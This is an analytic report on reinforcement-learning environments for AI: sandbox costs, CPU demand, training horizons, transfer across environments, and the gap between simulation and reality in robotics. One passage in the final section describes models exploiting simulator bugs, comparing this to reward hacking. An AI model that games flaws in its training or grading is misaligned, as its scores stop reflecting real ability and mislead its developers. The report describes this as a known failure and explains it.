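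*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) measured environments without a model, by running fixed sequences of commands on four kinds of container and virtual machine. The slowest kind took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest, but for a realistic software task the gap shrank to about 1.9 times. A rollout of 150 actions took between 23 and 43 seconds, a difference of 5,316 hours of machine time over a million rollouts.

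This looks like a minor expense, although Graviet and colleagues, who work for the sandbox vendor Daytona, present it as a significant one. If an hour on one of these machines costs $1, the slowest option adds about 1.2 cents to a rollout, which Greenblatt guessed costs $0.10 to $1 in total. The added cost would be several times higher if the sandbox also has to stay open while the model thinks, but it would usually still be well below the cost of the model.

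Much of this overhead is also avoidable. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaced containers with a lighter form of isolation and found that environments took much less time to prepare. Lightweight sandboxes need careful setup, because the conditions inside them can change a score. Yan and colleagues graded 500 correct solutions under different conditions, and 15 got inconsistent verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access.

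### From Dota to 380,000 sandboxes

Environments used to take a much larger share of the hardware. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 7,000 years of the game, by Cotra's count, and AlphaStar played 400,000 years of StarCraft. OpenAI trained its Dota system on 256 GPUs and about 128,000 ordinary processor (CPU) cores, or 500 cores per GPU. In the experiments with ready-made sandboxes, Yan and colleagues ran 128 rollouts at a time on 16 GPUs and gave each sandbox two virtual processors. That is 16 virtual processors per GPU, not counting grading, and each of those GPUs does far more computation than one from 2018. Models have grown enormously since OpenAI Five, while a software test takes about as much computation as it did then.

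Robotics researchers reduced the cost in another way, by moving the simulator onto the GPU. Nvidia's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, runs thousands of copies of a simulated robot on the same chip as the neural network that controls them. Training became 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a simulator on CPUs. This works because every copy performs the same physics calculations at the same moment. Copies of a web browser or compiler don't run in step like this, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) notes that most environments for language models run on CPU-only servers.

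Each environment is cheap, but the number of them has grown quickly. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. At its peak it had 11,858 running at once, each with only a tenth of a processor. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek operates on a larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and that one cluster of about 160 servers handles 3 million a day and up to 380,000 at once.

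That cluster has 30,000 processor cores, so at its busiest each core serves about 13 sandboxes. This is possible because around 90% of the sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processing power requested for them. Memory is harder to share because a sandbox's files and running programs stay in place until it ends, even while it does nothing. A typical sandbox lasts about 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Storage is also a problem because in one week DeepSeek's jobs used more than 150,000 different task workspaces, whose images came to over 130 terabytes, far more than one server can store. Since programs touch only 4 to 13% of the data in a typical image, DeepSeek's servers fetch each part only when it is needed.

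### A shortage of ordinary processors

Demand from AI has made server CPUs scarce in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis named reinforcement learning and AI coding as the main reasons demand rose early in the year. By July, Chinese cloud and internet companies had to sign long-term supply agreements (Hsiao, 2026, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*). In October, Intel's chief executive said the company had been unable to meet demand (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Intel's data center revenue had nonetheless grown 78% in a year (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*).

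It is unclear how much of this demand comes from training, because AI agents that work for customers also need CPUs. AMD's chief executive said such agents were a big part of the reason its server sales to cloud companies more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Not everyone faces a shortage. An executive at a firm that builds systems for ordinary businesses told Martin that he had not seen one, and suspected that the largest cloud companies were buying whatever they could get.

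AI developers are unusually well placed to withstand a CPU shortage. If sandboxes cost 4% as much as GPUs, a tripling of CPU prices would raise the cost of training by about 8%, which a developer would surely pay rather than leave its GPUs idle. A developer that couldn't buy more CPUs at any price could run more sandboxes on each CPU, as DeepSeek does. Intel blamed its difficulties on manufacturing problems, a lack of packaging material and an explosion at a factory. These problems may last a few quarters, but they give little reason to expect a delay of years.

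### Tasks that need AI chips themselves

The low figures for running cost come from tasks such as fixing bugs and would not hold for AI research. Suppose an agent has to improve a training method, and testing its idea takes eight GPUs for ten hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the environment would cost $240 per rollout. Erdil and colleagues put the model's own computation for a demanding task at $7.50, so the environment's cost, e, would be 32 times the model's, m. Over the 320 rollouts in their example, the environment would cost about $77,000 and the model $2,400.

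Tasks of this kind already exist on a small scale. DeepSeek's platform lends GPUs to sandboxes where a model writes and tests code for those chips. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that many training frameworks assume every action takes the same time, which is badly wrong if one action edits a line and another trains a neural network. These tasks may matter a great deal for transformative AI, since automating research is one of the main routes to it. But they are expensive mostly because they need more computing power, and more chips would relieve that need.

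### How long a model must act before it learns anything

The cost of a training run also depends on how much experience the model needs. In Cotra's formula, F × H × K × P^α, the model needs K × P^α samples of experience, each as long as the effective horizon, H. Doubling H therefore doubles the total experience.

Cotra worked through the case of a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She supposed that it takes an hour of play (3,600 seconds) to tell whether one version of the model learns better than another. For a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per second of experience, this gives:

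1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

This would have cost about $200 million at the prices she assumed for 2020. With a horizon of one second it would have cost under $60,000, and with a horizon of one year, nearly $2 trillion.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could beat people even with mediocre strategy.

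Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Professional Dota or StarCraft players practice for a few years, not thousands. Natural selection produced this efficiency by testing animals over whole lifetimes, and the average generation probably lasted months or years. Developers who want models that learn as efficiently may need to judge them over similar periods.

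Any useful training would mix short and long tasks, and Cotra describes three views of how they combine. On the first, short tasks dominate because predicting text teaches a model most of the concepts it needs, and it can then master longer tasks with very little extra practice. On the second, a fixed share of training, perhaps 1% or 10%, must be long tasks, and these dominate the cost. If the long tasks have a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least 4 days with a 1% share and 37 days with a 10% share.

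The third view lies in between. Short tasks teach part of what long ones require, so a model needs fewer and fewer examples as tasks get longer. Cotra uses horizons of 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds, which is about 32 years. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the longest taking whatever is left:

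H = q × 1 + q(1 − q) × 10 + q(1 − q)² × 100 + … + (1 − q)⁹ × 1,000,000,000

The average horizon is nine seconds when q is 0.9, about 15 minutes when it is 0.8, 25 days when it is 0.5, and about 4.4 years when it is 0.2. Training takes roughly 150,000 times as much computation at q = 0.2 as at q = 0.8. Each of the nine moves to a longer horizon multiplies the amount of data by 1 − q and the length of each sample by 10, so the computation doubles with each move at q = 0.8 and grows eightfold at q = 0.2.

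No one has measured q, and one number may not be enough to describe how much short tasks help with long ones. Cotra leaned towards the second view when she began her research and was very uncertain by the end. The choice affects her forecast more than almost anything about the environments. Her median estimate of the computation needed is 1e31 FLOP for short horizons and 1e38 for long ones.

Long horizons could also change how computation is divided between the model and its environment. Cotra observes that in some tasks the model need only act at the start, and the consequences then play out without it. For example, a model might spend an hour designing a business plan that a simulator then tests over ten simulated years. This saves a lot of model computation, but the simulator then accounts for most of the computation that remains.

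### A month's work inside a training run

Computers can run through months of experience in much less time, but only if every part of the task speeds up. The time for one rollout is roughly:

elapsed time = (thinking and writing time ÷ how much faster the model is) + waiting time

Cotra puts ordinary speech at about 2.5 words a second. A model that generates 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, which is about 30 times as fast. The table assumes that the model can do all of a person's thinking, reading and writing at 30 times the person's speed, and covers three hypothetical projects that would each take a person about a month. The last column assumes 150 updates, the number in one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, with each update starting only after the rollouts before it finish.

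| Project | Thinking and writing, for a person | Waiting | One rollout | 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with compiling and tests | 150 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours | 3 months |
| AI research, with training runs | 60 hours | 100 hours | 102 hours | 21 months |
| Biology, with three weeks of growing cells | 60 hours | 500 hours | 502 hours | 8.6 years |

A faster model would hardly help with the last two. Even if the model responded instantly, the AI research project would still take more than 20 months and the biology project about 8.6 years. Running more rollouts in parallel gives each update more data but doesn't shorten any single rollout. A company can't end this kind of delay by buying more chips, as it could with the others.

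However, letting rollouts continue while the GPUs update the model can shorten the wait. Gao and colleagues built a system that does this and only limits how outdated a rollout may be. If training still works with rollouts that began five updates earlier, the times in the last column fall by up to a factor of five, and the biology project takes about 21 months. Some of the waiting can also be reduced in other ways. Compilers run faster on better machines, researchers can often test an idea on a small neural network before a large one, and a learned world model might replace the cells if it were accurate enough.

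More importantly, models may not need to practice month-long projects at all. Cotra suggested several ways to avoid it. Experts could rate each stage of the work, so that the model learns without waiting for the final result. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together. The long-range part of a skill may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples. She expected such methods to require years of accumulated know-how, and thought it more plausible that they would cut horizons to minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

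Tasks are getting longer. Patel and AJ wrote in 2025 that tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours, and that every increase in length slows the whole training cycle. For work done entirely on computers, the resulting delay looks more like months than decades. But a forecast that requires models to learn biology by trial and error in real laboratories should allow for a long delay.

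### Whether more rollouts are worth their cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a poor use of computing power, however cheap the environments are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his case and replies to it. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing how the model's score on a mathematics competition rose with more computation during training or while answering. Using 100 times more computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take around 10,000 times more computation. Ord found that comparisons between o1 and two later models, o3 and GPT-5, broadly fit this pattern.

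He also argues that this kind of training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well. Companies then have to pay for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. If he is right on both counts, the growth in computing power that has driven recent progress will improve models much less from now on.

On this view, GPU costs would limit progress long before sandbox costs did. Reflection's training run used about 100 million rollouts. At $0.10 each, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, they would cost $10 million. Ten thousand times as many rollouts would cost $100 billion, including only about $4 billion for sandboxes.

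Epoch AI accepts that reasoning for longer often solves a problem more efficiently than training for longer, and that the hardest new tasks will be expensive at first. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of its charts and Ord had few data points from which to estimate the slopes. Better methods can also steepen the slope. In one study, an improved training recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as a standard one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one.

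Epoch AI estimated that the price of using a model with a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that the fall might slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

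If running the model became ten times cheaper and sandbox prices stayed the same, sandboxes that now cost 4% as much as the GPUs would cost 40% as much. So far, developers have tended to spend their savings on larger models and longer rollouts, which keeps the environment's share of the cost low. But environments could become a major expense for anyone who trains small, cheap models on the same tasks.

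In its reply, Epoch AI also thinks that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1, in large part because companies have built better and more diverse tasks and environments. If so, the poor returns Ord measured are partly due to the narrow range of problems OpenAI used to train its early reasoning models, and a company with better environments would get more from the same chips.

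## Which environments produce general ability

The number of environments developers need depends on how well the skills a model learns in them transfer to other work. If training in a few hundred environments makes a model better at almost any work, building them is a minor expense.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that environments that can produce general intelligence might be rare, which would be a reason to expect it to arrive later. Since then, models have developed broad ability through a kind of training that nobody designed as an environment, and researchers have begun to measure how much each additional environment improves a model.

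### Easy paths and hard paths

Training changes a neural network in small steps, each of which tends to raise its score a little. Ngo pointed out that an environment can therefore fail to produce general intelligence in two ways. A generally intelligent model may score no higher than a specialized one. Or general intelligence may score highest but be out of reach, because every small change toward it lowers a specialized model's score. For example, a model that plays a throwing game might do best if it understood physics, but training might keep refining its memorized angles without ever leading it to learn physics.

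The easy paths hypothesis, as Ngo called it, is that many environments strongly reward general intelligence and let training reach it through steady improvement. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks. If so, developers would need environments with special features, perhaps many interacting agents, realistic simulations or particular kinds of human feedback, and would have to find out which features matter.

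Ngo assumed that training methods would stay broadly the same and that researchers would give networks little built-in knowledge of how to reason. On these assumptions, what a powerful network learns depends mainly on its environment.

His main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess to require general intelligence, and Go and StarCraft later looked like similar tests. Each time, they built a program that was good at only that game. Developers can score a model only on the tasks they have, and even a wide range of tasks covers a small part of what a general intelligence should be able to do. Techniques that discourage memorization might help, but nobody knew whether they could produce the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics, an ability evolution never selected for.

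Human intelligence evolved in surroundings that no one designed to produce it, which seems to suggest that careful design is unnecessary. Ngo replied that this evidence is subject to a selection effect, which also complicates the evolution anchor, because any species able to ask the question must have evolved in an environment that produced intelligence. He also listed features of human history that may have been necessary, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a good voice. If intelligence required most of them at once, designing an environment that produces it could be difficult.

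Ngo proposed a thought experiment to get around the selection effect. Suppose another species had as many neurons as humans, with no added weight or energy use, and its brain could evolve for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. He expected most species to get better at what they already do, without ever reaching advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to benefit much from language, or cannot handle complex tools. He conceded that the thought experiment does not entirely remove the selection effect, because other animals share much of our evolutionary history. Sexual selection, for instance, may have been essential to intelligence, and it is far older than humans.

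Developers can give a model some things that evolution had to produce from scratch, such as language, but others may be harder to supply. Ngo doubted that simulations would soon let a model handle objects as freely as a hand does, and thought that learning to do science might take thousands or millions of example theories. He was very uncertain, and concluded only that hard paths to general ability were plausible enough to justify later forecasts.

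### Whether computation or tasks were missing

The main objection in the comments was that researchers lacked computing power and methods, and already had more environments than their agents could master. Few researchers would have said that a shortage of unsolved environments was their biggest problem. Lack of a simulator had never held back work on Go. No single agent could play all 57 games in the standard Atari set well, so hundreds more would not have helped. OpenAI's attempt to turn the internet into games had failed despite a huge supply of tasks. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just released, did not get through all of its training text once.

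Ngo replied that unsolved environments are weak evidence against his claim, because the question is how much closer to general intelligence researchers could get with better ones. An agent that masters all 57 Atari games may still be useless for anything else. He accepted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the following decades. He suggested asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation. If they would not, environments will become a bottleneck unless someone works on them first.

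For the first few years, text was the environment that produced general ability. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic and something about what people want. One commenter had expected general AI later than many colleagues did, largely because of hard paths, but had already moved the date closer after seeing GPT-3. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments matter less than he had thought.

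The success of text prediction does not show that environments that produce general ability are common. People wrote the text, so it already contains the products of general intelligence, and few other sources of training have that advantage. But it hardly matters for a forecast how rare such environments are, as long as developers have one that works and costs little.

Ngo still doubted that text alone would be enough. He thought GPT-3's fluency, like a chess program's skill, might show that the task requires less reasoning than people assumed. Another commenter blamed the design of the network and expected a better design to learn to reason from the same text. Later developments fit Ngo's view better. Developers kept the transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, and got much stronger reasoning by adding reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. However, they also used far more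 computation, which may explain some of the improvement. Ngo had suggested a similar approach, marking the parts of GPT-3's training text that contain good reasoning.

The objection was therefore right about 2020, when training larger models on existing text could still improve them a great deal. Ngo was also right that training on a different task could later produce abilities that text prediction had not. Whether this leads to a long delay depends on how far the new abilities carry over to other tasks.

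### From mathematics and code to other work

Researchers disagree about how much training environments improve general ability. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning preserved a model's existing abilities better than imitation did, and in which the gains carried over to other subjects. It also cites studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Most of this work used questions that a model answers in one turn, which are quite unlike a day of office work.

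Some skills carry over between related subjects. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One version was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and the other on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments. The second version scored higher on mathematics tests, although it was trained on fewer problems and none were about mathematics.

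In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse, training a small model on puzzles instead of mathematics. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that can generate endless problems, such as sorting a list, filling in a Sudoku or finding an integral. After the same number of training steps, this model beat one trained on 103,000 mathematics problems by about two percentage points across six tests of mathematics, coding and logic. It was ahead on coding, logic and most of the mathematics tests.

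These results show that variety helps within a family of reasoning problems that have short, checkable answers. They provide little evidence about tasks such as negotiating a contract or running a laboratory.

### Practice in one environment

Xi and colleagues measured transfer between environments that look quite different. They trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time: a shopping website, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested each model in all five.

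| Trained in | Gain there, 3B model | Average gain in the other four, 3B | Gain there, 7B model | Average gain in the other four, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Search engine | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Crafting game | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Household | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| Grid world | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The gains average 46 percentage points in the training environment and about 3 elsewhere, but some individual changes elsewhere were much larger. Training with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 29% to 47% but lowered its household score from 27% to 17%. Training in the grid world cut the model's shopping score to 10%. Xi and colleagues link weak transfer partly to differences in how environments present information and accept actions. For example, the grid world lists the valid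 actions at every step, while the shopping site does not.

Transfer within a single environment was excellent. Training the larger model on only the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60 points. A model can evidently learn a lot about how one website works without learning much about how to approach an unfamiliar one.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more optimistic and reports effective transfer between environments. Part of its evidence is that a training method developed for one text game also works for another game and for software repair. That result is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a skill in one environment and use it in another.

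### Adding more environments

Training on a large and varied collection of environments might produce general ability even if training on one environment mostly improves performance in that environment. To test this, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments and trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. All four models became more accurate on the 50 unseen environments with each larger set. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

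They also took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Training it for another 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average on the six tests by 3.4 points, while continuing with the original problems for more than three times as long added only 0.5 points. In this case, more computation did little until the model had something new to practice, as one would expect if a shortage of environments were limiting it.

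In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in up to 1,978 environments, each consisting of a database and tools for working with it. As the number of environments grew from zero, the model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose quickly up to about 500 environments and more slowly after that. About half of the gain came from a web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Part of the gain also comes from learning to use tools at all, because the starting model had no such training.

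*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns at a much smaller scale. Three models improved when their training collection grew from 50 environments to 75, and improved less when it grew from 75 to 85. But the second increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

Variety also helps when models learn by imitation. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes a program that turned 7,110 collections of scientific code into nearly 98,000 environments. A model then learned by copying recorded attempts at tasks in these environments. One experiment increased the share of code collections represented in the attempts from 20% to 100%, while keeping the number of attempts, their average difficulty and the mix of task types fixed. Scores on four scientific tests tended to rise as the share increased. On two of the tests,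 the model trained on the narrowest selection scored about the same as a model without this training, or worse. Making the environments harder had no consistent effect within the range tested.

### New worlds and new variants

A collection of 1,000 environments may contain 1,000 different programs, or 1,000 slightly altered copies of one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In its experiments, a "world" is a distinct software project, app or website. A "variant" changes how the model interacts with a world, for instance by giving it different tools or reporting test results in another format. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 environments in each run, changing only the number of worlds they came from. The table gives success rates on held-out tests.

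| Worlds × variants of each | Software repair | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

More worlds gave better results in every case, although the last doubling, from four to eight, added less than one point. That doubling also halved the number of variants per world, so the gain from four extra worlds alone would be larger.

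He and colleagues summarized their experiments with curves of this form:

loss = K × D^(−α) + L

Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one input, and L is the loss that remains however much of that input the model gets. A larger exponent α means the loss falls faster as the input increases. The exponent was 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for variants, about 0.25 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same tasks. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the loss above L, while doubling the number of attempts removes only 7% of the corresponding loss. Changing only the content of an environment, such as its starting data, helped even less. Extra tasks barely helped when the model had few environments to practice them in.

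An exponent of 0.44 still means steeply diminishing returns. To remove 90% of the removable loss, a developer would need about 190 times as many worlds, so one with 1,000 would need about 190,000. With variants alone, it would need about 3,700 times as many.

Such extrapolations are very uncertain, because the software experiments used at most 11 projects. Other runs by the same team leveled off sooner than the curves suggest. The model scored 28.1%, 30.4%, 31.2% and 31.5% with 64, 128, 256 and 512 variants of a single world, a Python tool for mathematics and coding problems. Each doubling added about a third as much as the one before, while the fitted curve implies roughly three quarters. One reason may be that the program that made the variants could produce only 384 different ones, so the last doubling did not double the number of different variants.

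The runs were also tiny. The largest used about 8e19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of AlphaStar's training compute in 2019. The exponent for environments rose slightly with model size, from 0.38 at 4 billion parameters to 0.43 at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore benefit more from varied environments, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### When a larger collection is worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments can lower performance. They collected 200 environments in which a model must act on what it sees in images. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 13.8% of single-step tasks in unseen environments before training, 17.6% after training on all 200, and 21.0% after training on 30 that the team selected for variety. On multi-step tasks, training on all 200 made the model slightly worse, while training on the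 selected 30 improved it. An 8-billion-parameter model also did better with the selected 30.

The team chose the environments by having another AI model break down recorded attempts into 72 basic abilities. A program then picked environments that added new abilities, avoiding any that resembled earlier picks or pushed the parameters of the model being trained in conflicting directions. Training on thirty environments chosen at random from different categories gave a score of 17.9% on single-step tasks, no better than one would expect from the full set, so the choice of environments mattered more than using fewer of them.

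All these runs had the same computing budget, so a model trained on 200 environments got much less practice in each. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not have trained enough in some environments. More computation might therefore shrink or eliminate the disadvantage. Part of the problem was specific to images. When the team replaced the images with text, training on a mixture instead of one environment at a time lowered the average score by 1.3%, compared with 10.7% for images.

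Training in a collection of environments can also harm performance on kinds of work the collection doesn't cover. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that models trained in its artificial tool-using environments improved on outside tests of tool use, although the smallest model did worse on one. When Dong and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version on software repair, it did worse than the model it started from. The learning method may also contribute to mixed results. *AutoEnv* (2025) compares several methods in deliberately dissimilar environments and finds that the method with the best average was often not the best in a given environment. In one environment, the score ranged from 52% to 88% depending on the method.

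### Building skills one at a time

Companies now build environments for particular skills, such as using a browser or filling in a spreadsheet. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Dwarkesh Patel sees the need to train models on individual workplace programs as a sign that they lack something basic. People do not have to practice every program they might need at work. They can learn a new one on the job, along with a particular employer's habits and exceptions, which no environment builder could anticipate.

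Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the environment company Mechanize, agree that the models of mid-2025 generalized poorly outside their training, but they think this was because the training was too narrow. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many new tasks given a few examples, because it was trained on so much varied text. The three founders expect a similar jump in generalization from reinforcement learning once developers train models in thousands of varied environments.

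Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make a similar case, without relying on GPT-3, in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They argue that more attempts and more tasks under fixed rules mainly make a model better under those rules. To learn to adapt, they say, a model has to train in many environments with different tools, rules and feedback, so that a fixed strategy keeps failing. They accept that a model that will always use the same tools may not need this variety. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advances will come from scaling environments rather than algorithms.

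Companies build skills one at a time, but this is not evidence for either side. They have to do it if Patel is right, and they would still do it at first if Mechanize is right, as they did with language tasks before GPT-3. They also have a commercial reason to do it, since customers will pay today for a model that can use a spreadsheet.

One weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that the internet supplied varied text at almost no cost, whereas someone has to make each environment. The results of He and colleagues suggest that using a program to generate thousands of variants of a few worlds is a poor substitute for having thousands of different worlds. AI models may be able to build new worlds cheaply, but that is a separate claim.

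Patel's reading need not imply a long delay either. Suppose training on one occupation's tasks doesn't help with any other occupation, and each of 1,000 occupations needs 1,000 tasks at the $1,000 per task that Erdil and colleagues consider plausible. The total is $1 billion, which the leading AI companies could afford. His argument is stronger if much of a job depends on details that differ between workplaces, because then no fixed set of tasks would be enough. Even so, a model that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at accounting might help invent a way for models to learn on the job.

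### An experiment that could decide

The two readings imply different things about how a model would handle work it has never practiced. To test them, developers could set aside 20 whole occupations, including their software, and train otherwise identical large models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 environments from other occupations, using the same amount of computation for each model. They would then measure each model's score on its first day in the new occupations and how much practice it needs to match a competent worker. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar measure, the score a model reaches after a given number of adaptation steps in a new environment.

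If Mechanize is right, the model trained on 10,000 environments should need far less practice than the one trained on 100, and eventually little more than a new employee does. If Patel is right, it might score somewhat higher on its first day but would still need about as much specialized training for each new occupation. The practice needed might instead fall slowly, say by half for every tenfold increase in environments. Training on more varied environments would then eventually produce general ability, but when it did would depend on how fast companies could build new environments.

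No published experiment comes close to this. The 50 unseen environments in the study by Zeng and colleagues are puzzles from the same collection as the training set, and the unseen software projects in the study by He and colleagues still involve the familiar task of fixing bugs. The models in these studies have at most 35 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The studies mainly measure how well a model performs in a new setting, while Patel's objection is about how quickly it learns there.

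## How well simulations stand in for the real world

A model can do well in many simulated environments and still fail at the work they imitate. Roboticists have studied this problem the longest, because their models eventually have to move real objects. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is any difference between a simulated environment and the real one, from the performance gap:

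performance gap = |average score in simulation − average score in reality|

No simulator matches the real world exactly, but a model can perform almost as well in the real world as in simulation if its behavior doesn't depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

### Where simulators go wrong

Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. Contact is especially hard to simulate because surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a grip can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators use simplified formulas for these effects to save computation, so a model that learned to grasp in simulation may drop real objects. Even the right formulas produce errors if the simulator has the wrong value for an object's weight or friction.

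Simulations leave out other effects entirely, such as the drop in a battery's voltage when a robot accelerates, which weakens its motors, and the wear on its joints over months of use. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset movements and react in basic ways, while real people respond to context and are often irrational. A delivery robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside might learn to drive straight at people.

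Training makes a simulator's errors worse, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores highest. If a bug lets a simulated gripper lift a box by pushing its fingers into the cardboard, the model may learn to lift boxes that way. This resembles reward hacking, except that the flaw is in the simulated physics rather than the grader. More training does not fix the problem and may help the model find more flaws.

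### Software, laboratories and people

A training copy of a software project can be almost exact, because it runs the same program as the original. Small differences remain. Amazon's sandboxes, for example, lacked internet access, which changed some verdicts on correct solutions. A larger omission is that a test suite doesn't check whether the customer wanted something else, or how hard the code will be for an engineer to maintain two years later.

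Laboratory science is much harder to simulate. A simulator can teach a model to plan experiments and operate equipment, but it cannot show what the research is meant to discover, such as how an unstudied compound affects living cells, unless existing theory or data already imply the answer.

For work such as teaching or negotiating, developers can have a language model play the other person, as *AutoForge* did with its simulated users. Language models are trained on a great deal of human conversation and are far more lifelike than simulated pedestrians. But a sales agent that practices on one learns what persuades language models, which may not persuade people. Nobody has shown how to simulate a company or a town faithfully enough for a model to learn the effects of a decision over several years.

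### Making simulated practice carry over

The most common remedy is domain randomization. Developers choose a plausible range for each setting they are unsure of, such as friction, lighting or camera position, and the simulator draws new values from those ranges for every attempt. Since the model isn't told the values, it has to learn behavior that works across the whole range, and it may then handle the real world as it would another variation of the simulation.

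*MolmoB0T* (2026) trained a model on 1.7 million demonstrations by simulated robots, with no data from real ones. The simulations drew on more than 200,000 indoor scenes and varied the lighting, textures, friction, weights and cameras. The model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for a leading model trained on over 10,000 hours of real-world data. A version for a mobile robot did worse at opening doors, succeeding in only 2 of 9 trials, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

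A second remedy is to fit the simulator to real measurements. In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020), researchers recorded a real robot's movements with motion-capture cameras, simulated the same tasks, and adjusted the simulators' settings to make the simulated movements match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Tuning can correct a wrong friction value, but it can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out.

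Developers can also add some real data to the training. In *V-CAGE* (2026), a robot trained on 10 real demonstrations succeeded in 20% of trials, and adding 250 simulated ones raised that to 55%. In *InstructMove* (2026), a robot trained on 200 simulated demonstrations reached the right object in 26 of 50 real trials and lifted it in 11. Ten times as many simulated demonstrations raised these figures only to 28 and 15, and a further 200 real ones raised them to 34 and 18. These are small samples, but they suggest that a little real data helps in ways that more simulation doesn't.

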